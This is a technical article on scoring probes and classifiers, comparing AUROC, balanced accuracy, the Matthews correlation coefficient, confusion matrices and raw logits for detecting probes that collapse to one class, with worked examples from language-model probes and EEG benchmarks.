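Yeats and colleagues chose AUROC to compare probes on 18 language models, because the models make tool-calling errors at different rates and AUROC does not depend on those rates. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a set of 100 positives and 100 negatives. Repeating each negative 99 times lowers the prevalence from 50% to 1%, but leaves the ROC curve unchanged. (This curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives falsely flagged at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it.)

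AUROC also distinguishes a shifted threshold from a loss of information. *Why2Speak* fine-tuned a language model to decide when to speak, using training sets in which the model should speak in 13%, 38% or 50% of the examples. On test data with about 13%, macro F1 fell from 0.455 to 0.372 to 0.357 as the training share rose. With the 50% mixture, AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.637 before fine-tuning, so the lower F1 does not appear to reflect a loss of ability. A small loss is still possible, because the confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.74 includes values below 0.637. The paper uses AUROC as the main score for its probes and balanced accuracy as a secondary one.

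However, a classifier can have a high AUROC and never detect anything. *MIRROR* (2026) describes an X-ray classifier that, at the default threshold, never assigned 11 of its 14 labels to any of 12,000 test studies. One of those 11 had a prevalence of 2.7% and an AUROC of 0.830. The paper attributes the failure to the threshold and the calibration of the scores rather than the representation. The middle column of the first table describes this situation.

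AUROC also depends on the mix of groups in the data. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) shows that changing the proportions of groups can reverse which of two scores has the higher AUROC, even if nothing changes within any group. This can happen because AUROC compares positives with negatives across groups as well as within them.

Those comparisons can make a collapsed probe appear to have signal. Suppose the 1,000 test items come from two prompt templates, 500 from each, and that 10 items from the first and 60 from the second are positive. A probe whose output depends only on the template gives every item from the first a probability of 0.02 and every item from the second 0.12. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each template but 0.69 over all the items. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 at the default threshold, but a threshold between the two outputs would raise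 that to 0.69 too.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the case for balanced accuracy in a different setting, where a classifier acts as a judge and measures how often language models misbehave. If a model misbehaves at rate x, the judge reports the rate

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x)

where TPR is the share of positives it catches and FPR the share of negatives it falsely flags. A difference Δx between two models therefore appears as (TPR − FPR)·Δx. The factor TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For a collapsed judge it is zero, so all models look equally safe.

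One of their examples has 83 violations among 1,000 items. Judge A finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy, F1 and macro F1, but A has higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 compared with 0.75. A judge that never reported a violation would have an accuracy of 0.917, higher than either A or B.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew the judges' TPR and FPR uniformly between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than guessing, which is not typical. The simulation left out AUROC, which they also consider independent of prevalence. AUROC needs scores, and some judges supply only labels.

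Probes do supply scores, so this practical advantage of balanced accuracy mostly disappears. Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold, and thresholds can be fragile. *Did you lie?* (2026) matched the published performance of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe only when it set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, as the released code did, rather than from the average score of each response, as the published description called for. Small changes, such as using a different layer, can also greatly change the share of deceptive responses that the probe catches.

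AUROC is therefore the better main score for judging what a representation contains, since the threshold is not a property of the representation. Balanced accuracy is more relevant to a probe that someone will use at a fixed threshold. Reporting both takes almost no extra work and helps to locate a failure. An AUROC of 0.98 with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 suggests a problem with the threshold, while values near 0.5 for both mean that the probe has no useful ranking either. With 70 positives and 930 negatives, a useless ranking typically gives an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, so a value of 0.55 is not evidence of a useful ranking.

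Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use AUROC to test whether a probe predicts a robot's failures in time, and balanced accuracy to test whether it identifies the kind of failure. Their version of AUROC counts only early detections and ignores false-alarm rates above 40%, which they consider impractical. They use balanced accuracy because some of the ten kinds of failure are much more common than others. On LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, they report improvements of up to 149% over a majority baseline for tasks seen in training. If all ten kinds occur in the test data, that baseline has a balanced accuracy of only 10%, so the largest improvement would bring the score to about 25%.

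A monitor may need a stricter measure than either. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that AUROC is equivalent to accuracy averaged over many class balances, with weights that depend on the model's scores, and that it cannot account for some errors mattering more than others. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) omits AUROC because it averages over false-alarm rates that nobody would accept in practice. It reports balanced accuracy and the share of positives caught at fixed false-alarm rates. In the running example, a limit of 1% allows nine false alarms. The working probe catches about 52 of the 70 positives within that limit, and so does the probe with the tiny weight once its threshold is low enough. The constant probe catches none, because any threshold flags either all 1,000 items or none.

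## What does the Matthews correlation coefficient show, and what does it hide?

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true and predicted labels. With two classes, it is 1 when every label is right, −1 when every label is wrong, and 0 on average when the predictions are unrelated to the true labels. A collapsed probe with an accuracy of 0.930 gets an MCC of 0, which can help expose the collapse. However, that 0 is assigned by convention, and a single correct positive prediction is enough to raise the MCC to a value that looks like a weak signal.

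### The formula and its undefined case

For two classes,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The working probe from the last section, with 52 true positives and 8 false positives, has an MCC of 0.79.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

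MCC = √[π(1 − π) / (γ(1 − γ))] × (TPR + TNR − 1)

Here π is the prevalence of positives, γ is the share of items the probe labels positive, and TPR and TNR are the shares of positives and negatives it labels correctly. The second factor is Youden's J. The first factor is large when the probe labels very few items positive.

If the probe labels nothing positive, TP and FP are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue for setting the value to 0. They replace the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a small number ε and let ε approach 0. In the running example, the MCC is then about 0.075·√ε, which also approaches 0. They add that 0 is also the expected value for a coin-tossing classifier.

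Software commonly follows this convention without warning the user. The scikit-learn source code hosted on GitVerse returns 0.0 whenever the product under the square root is zero. The library's F1 function warns users when its formula is undefined and lets them choose the returned value with the zero_division option, but its MCC function does neither. Scikit-learn's documentation for *matthews_corrcoef* describes 0 as "an average random prediction" and doesn't mention constant predictions. PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.matthews_corrcoef* calls the scikit-learn function, so it also returns 0. The R code in *classif mcc* returns the numerator when the denominator is zero, which also gives 0 for a constant prediction.

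The convention can also give correct predictions a low score. If a test set contains only negatives and the probe labels them all negative, Chicco and Jurman would set MCC to 1, but scikit-learn returns 0. A user who expected 1 reported this on GitHub, in *Add zero_division for single class prediction in MCC* (2024). This is likely to happen when a researcher scores small groups separately. At a prevalence of 7%, about 23% of random groups of 20 items contain no positives.

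### What a reported 0 can mean

At least three different probes can get an MCC of 0 on the 1,000 test items:

| Probe | Items labelled positive | MCC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 0 | 0 by convention | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | about 500 | 0 on average | about 0.50 |
| Good ranking, nothing above 0.5 | 0 | 0 by convention | 0.98 |

MCC alone does not distinguish the three probes. The number of items labelled positive separates the coin toss from the other two, and AUROC separates the last probe from the first two.

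A column of MCC values that are all exactly 0 almost certainly comes from constant predictions, because random guesses rarely score exactly 0. For n test items, the MCC of random guesses has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.03 here. A coin toss would therefore score exactly 0 only about once in 400 runs, though its score would round to 0.00 about once in eight.

The scoring code, rather than the probe, can make the predictions constant. A user of a TensorFlow add-on reported on GitHub that its MCC was always 0 for a network with a single output neuron. The code probably took the position of the largest output as the predicted class, and with one output that position never changes. Large test sets can cause a different error in hand-written code. The product under the square root grows with the fourth power of the number of items and exceeds the range of 64-bit integers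 at about 55,000 items. A probe scored on every token soon reaches that number. Scikit-learn avoids this error by converting the counts to floating point first.

### Near-collapse

A probe that labels one or two items positive is almost as useless as one that labels none, but its MCC can be clearly above 0:

| Positives found (of 70) | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
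| 0 | 0 | 0.930 | 0.500 | 0 by convention |
| 0 | 1 | 0.929 | 0.499 | −0.009 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.507 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.507 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.940 | 0.571 | 0.366 |
| 52 | 8 | 0.974 | 0.867 | 0.789 |

If the probe labels only one item positive, and does so correctly, MCC is 0.115 even though the probe misses 69 of the 70 positives. Youden's J is only 0.014, but the first factor in the second formula multiplies it by 8 because the probe labels so few items positive. The limit argument for setting 0/0 to 0 involves the same effect. √ε rises steeply near zero, so even one item changes the score considerably.

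MCC jumps more when there are fewer positives. With P positives and many more negatives, a probe with one true positive and no false positives has an MCC of about 1/√P, which is 0.12 for 70 positives and 0.71 for two.

An MCC of 0.115 is also weak evidence that the probe has learned anything. It lies 3.6 standard deviations above 0 by the rule for random guesses, which would normally be convincing. But that rule assumes a roughly normal distribution, and here the probe flagged only one item. A probe that flagged one item at random would get exactly this score 7% of the time, by being right. If it flagged two at random, at least one would be positive 13.5% of the time.

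Probes that fail in very different ways can have nearly the same MCC. The Qwen probe of Bonás and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but its MCC works out to 0.108 because almost all its positive predictions were false. The probe in the table above has a low MCC because it missed almost all the positives.

### Averages and bootstrap intervals

An average MCC can hide runs in which the probe collapsed. Suppose a researcher trains the same probe from five random seeds and gets MCCs of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0 and 0. Three of the probes found perhaps 33 of the 70 positives each, with 14 false alarms, and the other two predicted only the majority class. The average is 0.33, which a single probe could also get by finding 20 of the positives with 22 false alarms. Someone who saw only the average might therefore conclude that every run found a weak signal and that the representation holds little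 usable information. The five separate scores suggest instead that training is unreliable.

The standard deviation across seeds, 0.30, suggests that something is wrong, but many tables leave it out. The median, 0.55, completely hides the two failures. Reporting undefined values as missing instead of 0 doesn't reliably help, because many averaging functions skip missing values and would also return 0.55. To show the failures, the researcher has to list the runs or count the collapsed ones.

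A bootstrap interval can make a collapse look like a precise measurement. The usual method resamples the test items with replacement many times, computes MCC on each resample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. If every prediction is "negative", the same is true in every resample, so MCC is always 0 and the interval runs from exactly 0 to 0. Its width doesn't indicate how precisely the researcher has measured the signal. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 and no score above the threshold gets the same interval.

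The interval is more informative for the near-collapsed probe with one correct positive. It runs from 0 to about 0.21, and the lower end is 0 because about 37% of resamples leave out the one item that the probe labelled positive. But even a good interval describes only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. It cannot show whether another training seed would have worked, because the predictions stay the same in every resample.

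### Many classes

Gorodkin extended the coefficient to any number of classes in 2004. Let N be the number of items, c the number labelled correctly, tₖ the number that truly belong to class k, and pₖ the number that the probe assigns to it. Then

MCC = (c·N − Σₖ tₖpₖ) / √[(N² − Σₖ pₖ²)(N² − Σₖ tₖ²)]

For two classes this equals the earlier formula. If the probe assigns every item to class m, then c = tₘ and pₘ = N, so the numerator and the first bracket in the denominator are both zero, and the result is again 0/0.

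With more than two classes, the lowest possible MCC is not always −1. Suppose six items belong to three classes of two, and the probe assigns one item from each class to each of the other two classes. Every prediction is wrong, but MCC is −0.5.

A partial collapse is harder to see with many classes. Suppose the 1,000 items fall into six common classes of 155 items and seven rare classes of 10. A probe labels every common item correctly but assigns all 70 rare items to one of the common classes. Its MCC is 0.92, but its balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, is only 0.46. Gorodkin's formula counts items, so classes that contain 7% of the items can have little effect on the MCC.

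### A release rule for a shell-script probe

entrenar, an open-source library for training models, includes a linear probe that labels shell scripts safe or unsafe from the frozen embeddings of CodeBERT, a language model for code. The library's rule for releasing the probe requires an accuracy above 0.935 and a 95% bootstrap interval for MCC whose lower end is above 0.2. The probe must also detect at least half of a set of new unsafe scripts that share no wording with the training data.

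One of the library's own tests uses 100 labels, 93 of them safe, and a classifier that always answers "safe". The classifier's accuracy is 0.93, so it fails the accuracy condition by half a percentage point. If 95% of the scripts were safe, it would pass that condition. It would still fail the MCC condition, because its MCC interval is 0 to 0 at any class balance.

Using the lower bound of MCC instead of MCC itself can change whether a probe passes. On that 100-item test set, a probe that found one of the seven unsafe scripts and raised no false alarm would have an accuracy of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.37. It would pass both the accuracy condition and a requirement that MCC itself exceed 0.2. But more than a third of the bootstrap samples would omit its one detection, so the lower bound would be 0 and the rule would reject it.

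bashrs, a shell-script tool that uses entrenar's code, applies a weaker check in its training command. It compares MCC with 0.3 and 0.4, without an interval, and reports whether the probe beats a keyword search and an automatic code checker. The probe with one detection would pass the keyword comparison. Notes in the bashrs code put the keyword search at about 0.3 to 0.5, so a probe could pass at 0.35 and still be worse than searching for words like "sudo". The training command does print all four counts of the confusion matrix beside the MCC, where a user could spot a near-collapse.

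The accuracy condition mainly rules out probes with many false alarms. With its threshold lowered to 0.07, the working probe in the running example has an MCC of 0.66, far above the required level, but its 62 false alarms leave its accuracy at 0.933, just below the level required for accuracy. Whether this is a good reason to reject the probe depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed unsafe script.

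A probe can satisfy both conditions and still miss most positives. On the 1,000 items, a probe that finds 10 of the 70 positives with no false alarms has an accuracy of 0.940 and an MCC with a lower bound of about 0.25. It is likely to fail only the requirement to detect half of the new unsafe scripts.

When a linear probe fails either the accuracy or the MCC condition, entrenar recommends fine-tuning the top two layers of CodeBERT, which means training about 15 million parameters instead of 1,538. The recommendation depends only on the two scores, so it would be the same whether the probe collapsed because its features were badly scaled or because the embeddings lacked the information.

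### The dispute over unbalanced data

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. One of their six use cases is a classifier tested on 91 positives and 9 negatives. It labels 99 of the 100 items positive, and its only negative prediction is wrong. This near-collapse shows in its MCC of −0.03, but not in its accuracy of 0.90 or its F1 of 0.95.

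If the classifier's one negative prediction in this example had been right, MCC would have been 0.32, even though the classifier would still have mislabelled eight of the nine negatives. Chicco and Jurman hold that MCC is high only when a classifier gets most positives and most negatives right. This is fair if "high" means above about 0.7, but a probe that finds only 20 of 70 positives, with no false positives, scores 0.52.

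Critics object that MCC depends on prevalence. *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) concludes that the score "deteriorates seriously" on unbalanced data and is unsuitable for it. This contradicts scikit-learn's documentation, which describes MCC as a balanced measure. The second formula shows how the score can fall. If the working probe kept the same TPR and TNR, its MCC would be 0.76 with equal classes, 0.79 at 7% positives, 0.58 at 1% and 0.24 at 0.1%. The probe would be no worse at telling the two classes apart, but at 0.1% positives about 92% of its positive predictions would be false.

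Chicco and colleagues accept that MCC depends on prevalence, but they regard its sensitivity to false positives as a strength. They point out that MCC is the geometric mean of Youden's J and a matching quantity for the predictions, which is the share of positive predictions that are right plus the share of negative predictions that are right, minus 1. A high MCC therefore requires positive predictions to be mostly right, as well as few missed positives. They also concede that no single score contains everything in a confusion matrix, and that it may be best to ignore MCC if the class balance of a test set is arbitrary. This last point matters for probes because researchers often choose how many positive and negative examples to collect.

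Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, raise a different objection, to using MCC to choose a threshold. They simulated 100,000 items from two overlapping normal distributions, fitted a logistic regression and picked the threshold with the highest MCC. At a prevalence of 30%, the resulting classifier caught 77% of the positives. At 5% prevalence it caught 51%, and at 1% only 32%, although the two distributions were the same throughout. Tuning a probe's threshold by MCC may therefore push the probe towards predicting the majority class.

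Their remedy is to add a constant d to both parts of the first factor:

robust MCC = √[(d + π(1 − π)) / (d + γ(1 − γ))] × (TPR + TNR − 1)

With d = 0, the score is ordinary MCC, and as d grows it approaches Youden's J. For any positive d, a constant prediction scores exactly 0 without a division by zero. A positive d also largely solves the near-collapse problem. With d = 0.1, the score of the probe with one correct positive drops from 0.115 to 0.018, while the working probe's score drops only from 0.79 to 0.75.

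In the simulation with 1% positives, choosing the threshold by robust MCC with d = 0.1 instead of ordinary MCC raised the share of positives caught from 32% to 70%, but it also raised the number of false alarms from about 600 to about 7,000. Ordinary MCC would be the better guide if someone had to check every alarm by hand.

Much of the disagreement disappears when a researcher compares probes on one test set with a realistic class balance, because prevalence is then the same for every probe. The disagreement matters when class balance differs between datasets, layers or tasks, because a change in MCC may reflect prevalence alone.

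Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, propose MCC as the standard score in place of AUROC. In 2020 they had recommended MCC when a threshold was available and areas under curves when it was not. The earlier position suits probing better, because MCC is 0 for a probe that ranks almost every positive above almost every negative but whose scores never cross the threshold.

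## What do the confusion matrix and the probe's raw outputs reveal?

The confusion matrix shows whether a probe gives all or nearly all items the same label. A researcher also needs the probe's logits to find out why.

### Reading the matrix

A confusion matrix usually has true classes as rows and predicted labels as columns. When a probe has fully collapsed, every column except the one for the class it always predicts contains only zeros. Recall, the correct count in a class's row divided by the row total, is therefore 1 for that class and 0 for every other class.

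The table gives the four counts for different probes on the 1,000 test items.

| Probe | TN | FP | FN | TP | Recall, negatives | Recall, positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collapse | 930 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Near-collapse | 929 | 1 | 69 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.014 |
| Random guesses, 7% positive | 865 | 65 | 65 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Working probe | 922 | 8 | 18 | 52 | 0.991 | 0.743 |

The near-collapsed probe labels only two items positive, although 70 are. At the default threshold, a small total in the positive column is a reason to look at the logits. It isn't always a fault, because the operator of a monitor may have set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

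The random guesser labels the right number of items positive, but about 93% of each row of its confusion matrix is in the negative column and 7% in the positive one. When both rows have the same proportions, the predictions carry no information about the true class. A full collapse is the extreme case, in which the proportions are 100% and 0%.

Some software swaps rows and columns, so a collapse appears as an empty row. In the usual layout, an empty row would mean that the test set has no items of that class. The totals show which layout the software used, because those for the true classes must be 930 and 70.

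With more than two classes, a probe may use some labels and never use others. Suppose the 70 positives are harmful requests, 50 about fraud and 20 about malware, and a three-class probe gives this matrix:

| | Predicted harmless | Predicted fraud | Predicted malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 922 | 8 | 0 |
| Fraud | 12 | 38 | 0 |
| Malware | 8 | 12 | 0 |

The probe never predicts malware, yet its accuracy is 0.960 and its MCC is 0.67. The malware row of the confusion matrix shows that the probe labelled 12 of the 20 malware items as fraud, so it may have detected that those items were harmful and failed only to distinguish malware from fraud.

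Balanced accuracy is 0.58 in this example. A probe that predicts only m of K classes has a recall of 0 for the others, so its balanced accuracy cannot exceed m/K. A three-class probe with a balanced accuracy above 2/3 must therefore predict all three classes.

### A matrix for every fitted probe

Summing the confusion matrices of several probes can hide a collapse, just as averaging their MCCs can. If three of five runs match the working probe and two collapse, the summed matrix shows 156 of 350 positives found and 24 false alarms. No column is empty, so the matrix looks like it came from five mediocre probes.

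The same can happen in cross-validation, where the researcher splits the data into folds and tests each fold with a probe trained on the others. If the classes are about equally common, the probe for one fold may predict only "positive" and the probe for the next only "negative". Each fold's confusion matrix then has an empty column, but the sum of the matrices resembles that of a probe guessing at random.

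*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* is a good example of reporting. One of its probes reads the state of a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, just before it responds to a question, and predicts whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer. The study prints this matrix for the best layer:

| | Predicted wrong answer | Predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 369 | 33 |
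| Refusal | 25 | 122 |

Both columns of the confusion matrix have large counts, and the recalls for the two classes are 0.918 and 0.830. The study includes the matrix on the grounds that the probe's accuracy of 0.894 is misleading on its own when the classes are unequal.

The counts add up to all 549 items, so the matrix appears to combine the five cross-validation folds. It still rules out a collapse in any of them. The folds have equal class proportions, so each contains 29 or 30 refusals. A probe that predicted only "wrong" in one fold would have missed all its refusals, but the whole matrix has only 25 misses. A probe that predicted only "refusal" in one fold would have mislabelled about 80 wrong answers, and the whole matrix has only 33 such errors.

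The same study plots accuracy for five targets at 29 depths. With five folds, that makes 725 fitted probes for one model. A table of the smallest column total for each target and depth would be enough to catch a full or near collapse, without printing all 725 confusion matrices.

When the classes are less balanced, recall for the rarer class can vary much more at a given accuracy. For another model, Llama 3.2 3B, the study's probe for refusals and wrong answers is 95.8% accurate, compared with 91.9% for always giving the majority label. The rarer class makes up 8.1% of the items, and the probe gets 4.2% of all items wrong. Its recall for the rarer class is only 48% if all these errors are misses, but 100% if they are all false alarms.

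### Two probes with the same matrix

The confusion matrix cannot show why a column is empty, because all four causes from the first section can produce the same counts. The probe's raw outputs help narrow down the cause.

Two probes from earlier sections label all 1,000 test items negative. One receives the same activation vector for every item, so its logits are identical. The other's only informative feature barely varies, and scikit-learn's default penalty has kept that feature's weight small.

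| Measurement | Identical logits | Slightly varying logits |
|---|---|---|
| Items labelled positive | 0 | 0 |
| Range of the logits | −2.59 to −2.59 | about −2.65 to −2.49 |
| Standard deviation of the logits | 0 | 0.024 |
| Log loss | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.983 |
| Positives among the 60 highest scores | no ranking, all tied | 52 |

The highest of the varying logits is 2.49 below the default threshold, a gap of about 100 times their standard deviation. But lowering the threshold to a probability of about 0.073 would give the same confusion matrix as the working probe.

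Rounding the saved outputs can easily obscure the difference between these two probes. The probe with varying logits gives probabilities between about 0.066 and 0.077. After rounding to two decimals, about 10 of the positives have 0.08 and nearly all other items have 0.07, so the AUROC falls from 0.98 to about 0.57. Researchers should therefore save the logits at full precision.

Comparing the size of w·x with the intercept b can be very misleading, because gradient descent changes the weights even when the input is constant. If the constant vector has length 10, training from zero ends with w·x = −2.56 and b = −0.03, so w·x is 100 times the size of b.

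It is better to compare the standard deviation of w·x across items with the logit for the average input, w·x̄ + b. For the probe with varying logits, these are 0.024 and −2.59. For the best probe on the same feature, they are 3.8 and −6.46, so the probe labels an item positive if its w·x is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

### Comparing the loss with the label entropy

The intercept-only solution has a training loss equal to the label entropy, which is 0.254 in the running example. The loss compared with this value should exclude the weight penalty.

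A training loss well above the entropy means that even the intercept is wrong. For example, the earlier probe that Adam moved too slowly would have a loss of 0.64, which suggests that training ended too early or used too small a learning rate.

A training loss slightly below the entropy is harder to interpret, because useless features lower it too. In unpenalized logistic regression on n examples, d features unrelated to the label lower the training loss by about d/(2n) on average when n is much larger than d. With 10 features and 1,000 examples, that is 0.005. A real signal lowers the loss of the probe with slightly varying logits by only 0.004.

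The useless features raise the loss on new data by about as much as they lower it on the training data, so held-out loss is the better guide. The right baseline is the loss from predicting the training prevalence for every held-out item. This equals the entropy of the held-out labels only if the two sets have the same prevalence.

The loss can also reveal an error in the scoring code. If a probe gives every positive item a probability of 0.5 or less, each of those items has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693. With 7% positives, the average loss must be at least 0.07 × 0.693, or about 0.049. If the test loss is lower than this and the confusion matrix shows no predicted positives, the predicted labels cannot have come from the same scores at a threshold of 0.5.

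### Which causes remain possible

If the logits are identical for every example, the threshold alone can't be the problem, because no threshold could separate the examples. The inputs may be constant, or they may vary without affecting the output. This second case can occur when a penalty sets all the weights to exactly zero, or when every hidden unit in a shallow probe outputs zero for every input. The checks on the saved activations show whether the inputs are constant. Neither those checks nor the logits show whether varying inputs contain a signal.

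If the logits rank unseen items well, the inputs are not constant and do contain a signal. Two explanations remain, and calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, can distinguish them. Among the 60 highest-scoring items in the worked example, 52 (87%) are positive, but the probe's average predicted probability is about 0.074. These probabilities are far too low, so the probe's weights are too small.

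By contrast, in the first section's example of a threshold problem, about 43% of the items with a predicted probability of 0.43 were positive, so the weights needed no correction.

If the logits vary but the AUROC is near 0.5, the inputs may carry no signal about the label. The probe may also have trained poorly, since large irrelevant features can obscure a useful one and a probe with many features can fit noise. Distinguishing these explanations requires control runs.

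An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the scores contain a strong signal with the wrong sign. The solver that penalised a large intercept produced this pattern in an earlier example, where the AUROC would be about 0.02 instead of 0.98. Swapped labels would have the same effect.

### Signs of collapse in published scores

Many papers report only summary scores, but some values can still suggest that a probe has collapsed. A probe that always predicts the same class has a balanced accuracy of exactly 1/K if all K classes occur in the test set. Its accuracy equals that class's share of the test set, and its MCC is 0 by convention.

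Cohen's kappa, another common score, is also 0. It compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e), where e = Σₖ tₖpₖ / N²

Here a is the accuracy, e is the agreement expected by chance, tₖ is the number of items in class k, and pₖ is the number of items that received label k. If every item gets the same label, a and e both equal the share of items in that class, so kappa is 0 without any special convention.

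Macro F1 helps to confirm the suspicion. If the probe always predicts a class that makes up a share q of the test set, then

macro F1 = 2q / (K(1 + q))

A reader who knows the class shares can check whether the published value matches. If the shares are unknown, the formula gives the share of the class the probe would have been predicting.

Any one of these signs can appear even when the probe has not collapsed. A probe that correctly identifies 40 of the 70 positives and produces 40 false positives has an accuracy of 0.930, the same as one that always predicts the majority class. Identical scores across random seeds suggest a collapse if the seed affects the probe's starting weights or the data split. But a logistic regression solver that always starts from zero gives the same result for every seed on the same split, whether or not the probe works.

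Averaging results over several runs can hide all signs of collapse. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes on frozen networks for EEG recordings and averages each result over three or five runs with different data splits. If one of three two-class probes collapsed to a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the other two scored 0.70, the average would be an unremarkable 0.63.

The word "collapse" is not a reliable sign of majority-class prediction either. Lu and colleagues use it for the drop to near-chance performance that most networks showed when 60% or 80% of the recording channels were set to zero. A near-chance score can come from predicting the same label every time or from varied predictions that are mostly noise.

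*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses "collapse" to describe a probe that still predicted both labels. The probe predicted whether Gemma 2 2B would answer a question correctly. On a different set of questions, without retraining, its accuracy was 38.3%. Always predicting the majority label would have scored 80.2%, and always predicting the other label 19.8%, so the probe must have used both. It mislabelled at least 52% of the majority class, which suggests that its logits had shifted relative to the threshold. AUROC would show whether the probe still tended to rank questions the model answered correctly above those it got wrong.

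### Reading the EEG-Arena tables

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents EEG-Arena, a benchmark released in September 2026. It compares 30 foundation models, networks pretrained on large collections of EEG recordings, with 25 supervised baselines, which learn each task from its labelled data. The appendix tables report balanced accuracy, kappa and macro F1 as percentages, and several rows have a kappa of 0.00% and a score of 33.33%.

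A probe that always predicts the same label has a balanced accuracy of 33.33% in a three-class task, and a macro F1 of 33.33% in a two-class task with equally sized classes. The table lists some of the relevant rows. "New subjects" means that the test recordings come from people who were not in the training data.

| Task | Classes | Model | Training mode | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
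| TUSL 2, new subjects | 3 | EEGWaveNet, HSLT, DBConformer | Supervised baseline | 33.33 | 0.00 | 11.65 |
| TUSL 2, new subjects | 3 | TSception | Supervised baseline | 33.33 | 0.00 | 17.39 |
| MigraineDB 5, new subjects | 2 | EEGWaveNet | Supervised baseline | 50.00 | 0.00 | 33.33 |
| MigraineDB 5, new subjects | 2 | LUNA-huge | Foundation model, mode not labelled | 50.00 | 0.00 | 33.33 |
| MigraineDB 5, new subjects | 2 | TMSA-Net | Supervised baseline | 50.00 | 0.00 | 49.96 |
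| HGD 1, 25% of training data | 3 | EEGPT | Linear probe | 33.33 | 0.00 | 16.92 |
| HGD 1, 2% of training data | 3 | CBraMod | Linear probe | 33.33 | 8.78 | 25.81 |

The TUSL task is to distinguish normal background activity, slowing and seizures. The four models in these rows are not linear probes, so their failure is not evidence about a frozen representation. By the macro F1 formula, EEGWaveNet, HSLT and DBConformer would each have been predicting a class that makes up about 21% of the test set, and TSception one that makes up about 35%. The remaining class would then make up about 44%, so none of the four was predicting the most common test label. Checking only for accuracy equal to the majority share would have missed all of them.

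On MigraineDB 5, TMSA-Net's predictions were as uninformative as EEGWaveNet's, with the same balanced accuracy and kappa, but TMSA-Net did not collapse to one class. Its macro F1 of 49.96% is possible only if it predicted both labels almost equally often.

Identical scores across different models are another sign that the probes predict only one class. On EEGMat, where the task is to tell mental arithmetic from rest, eight models score exactly 50.00%, 0.00% and 43.20% when training and test data come from the same people. The macro F1 of 43.20% implies that the class they predicted makes up 76% of the test set, so each model's plain accuracy would be 76%.

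On MigraineDB tasks 6 to 9, every model tested on new subjects has a kappa of 0.00% or a dash, including models whose balanced accuracy is far from 50%. On task 6, ATCNet has a balanced accuracy of 50.72% and a macro F1 of 33.65%, while EEGNet has 100% for both and a dash for kappa. These values fit a test set in which every recording belongs to one class. Kappa would then be 0 for any set of predictions with at least one error and 0/0 for a perfect one, so a kappa of 0 would not show that a model predicts only one class. A model that did so would have a balanced accuracy of either 0% or 100% on such a test set, depending on the label it predicts.

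The HGD rows do come from linear probes, which Chen and colleagues trained on increasing shares of the data for a three-class task about hand and foot movements. With 2%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the training data, the EEGPT probe had a balanced accuracy of 33.33% and a kappa of 0.00%, which is what a collapsed probe would score. CBraMod's probe had the same balanced accuracy with 2% of the data, but its kappa was 8.78%, so it can't have predicted the same class for every input.

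With all the training data, the EEGPT probe's balanced accuracy was 34.52% and its kappa 1.78%. Its macro F1 had risen to 31.19%, so it was now predicting several labels, but its predictions were hardly better than guesses. Training the whole EEGPT network on the same data gave a balanced accuracy of 54.35%. The recordings therefore contain a usable signal, but this result doesn't show whether the frozen features contained it, because training the whole network changes its features.

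## Which control baselines separate a failed probe from an uninformative representation?

In a negative control, such as training on shuffled labels, a sound method should find nothing. Negative controls guard against probes that score well for the wrong reason, but a collapsed probe passes them all because it finds nothing even when a signal is present. Showing that a probe could not have found a signal usually takes a positive control, in which the probe must succeed at a task such as reading out a property that the activations certainly contain.

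### The majority guess

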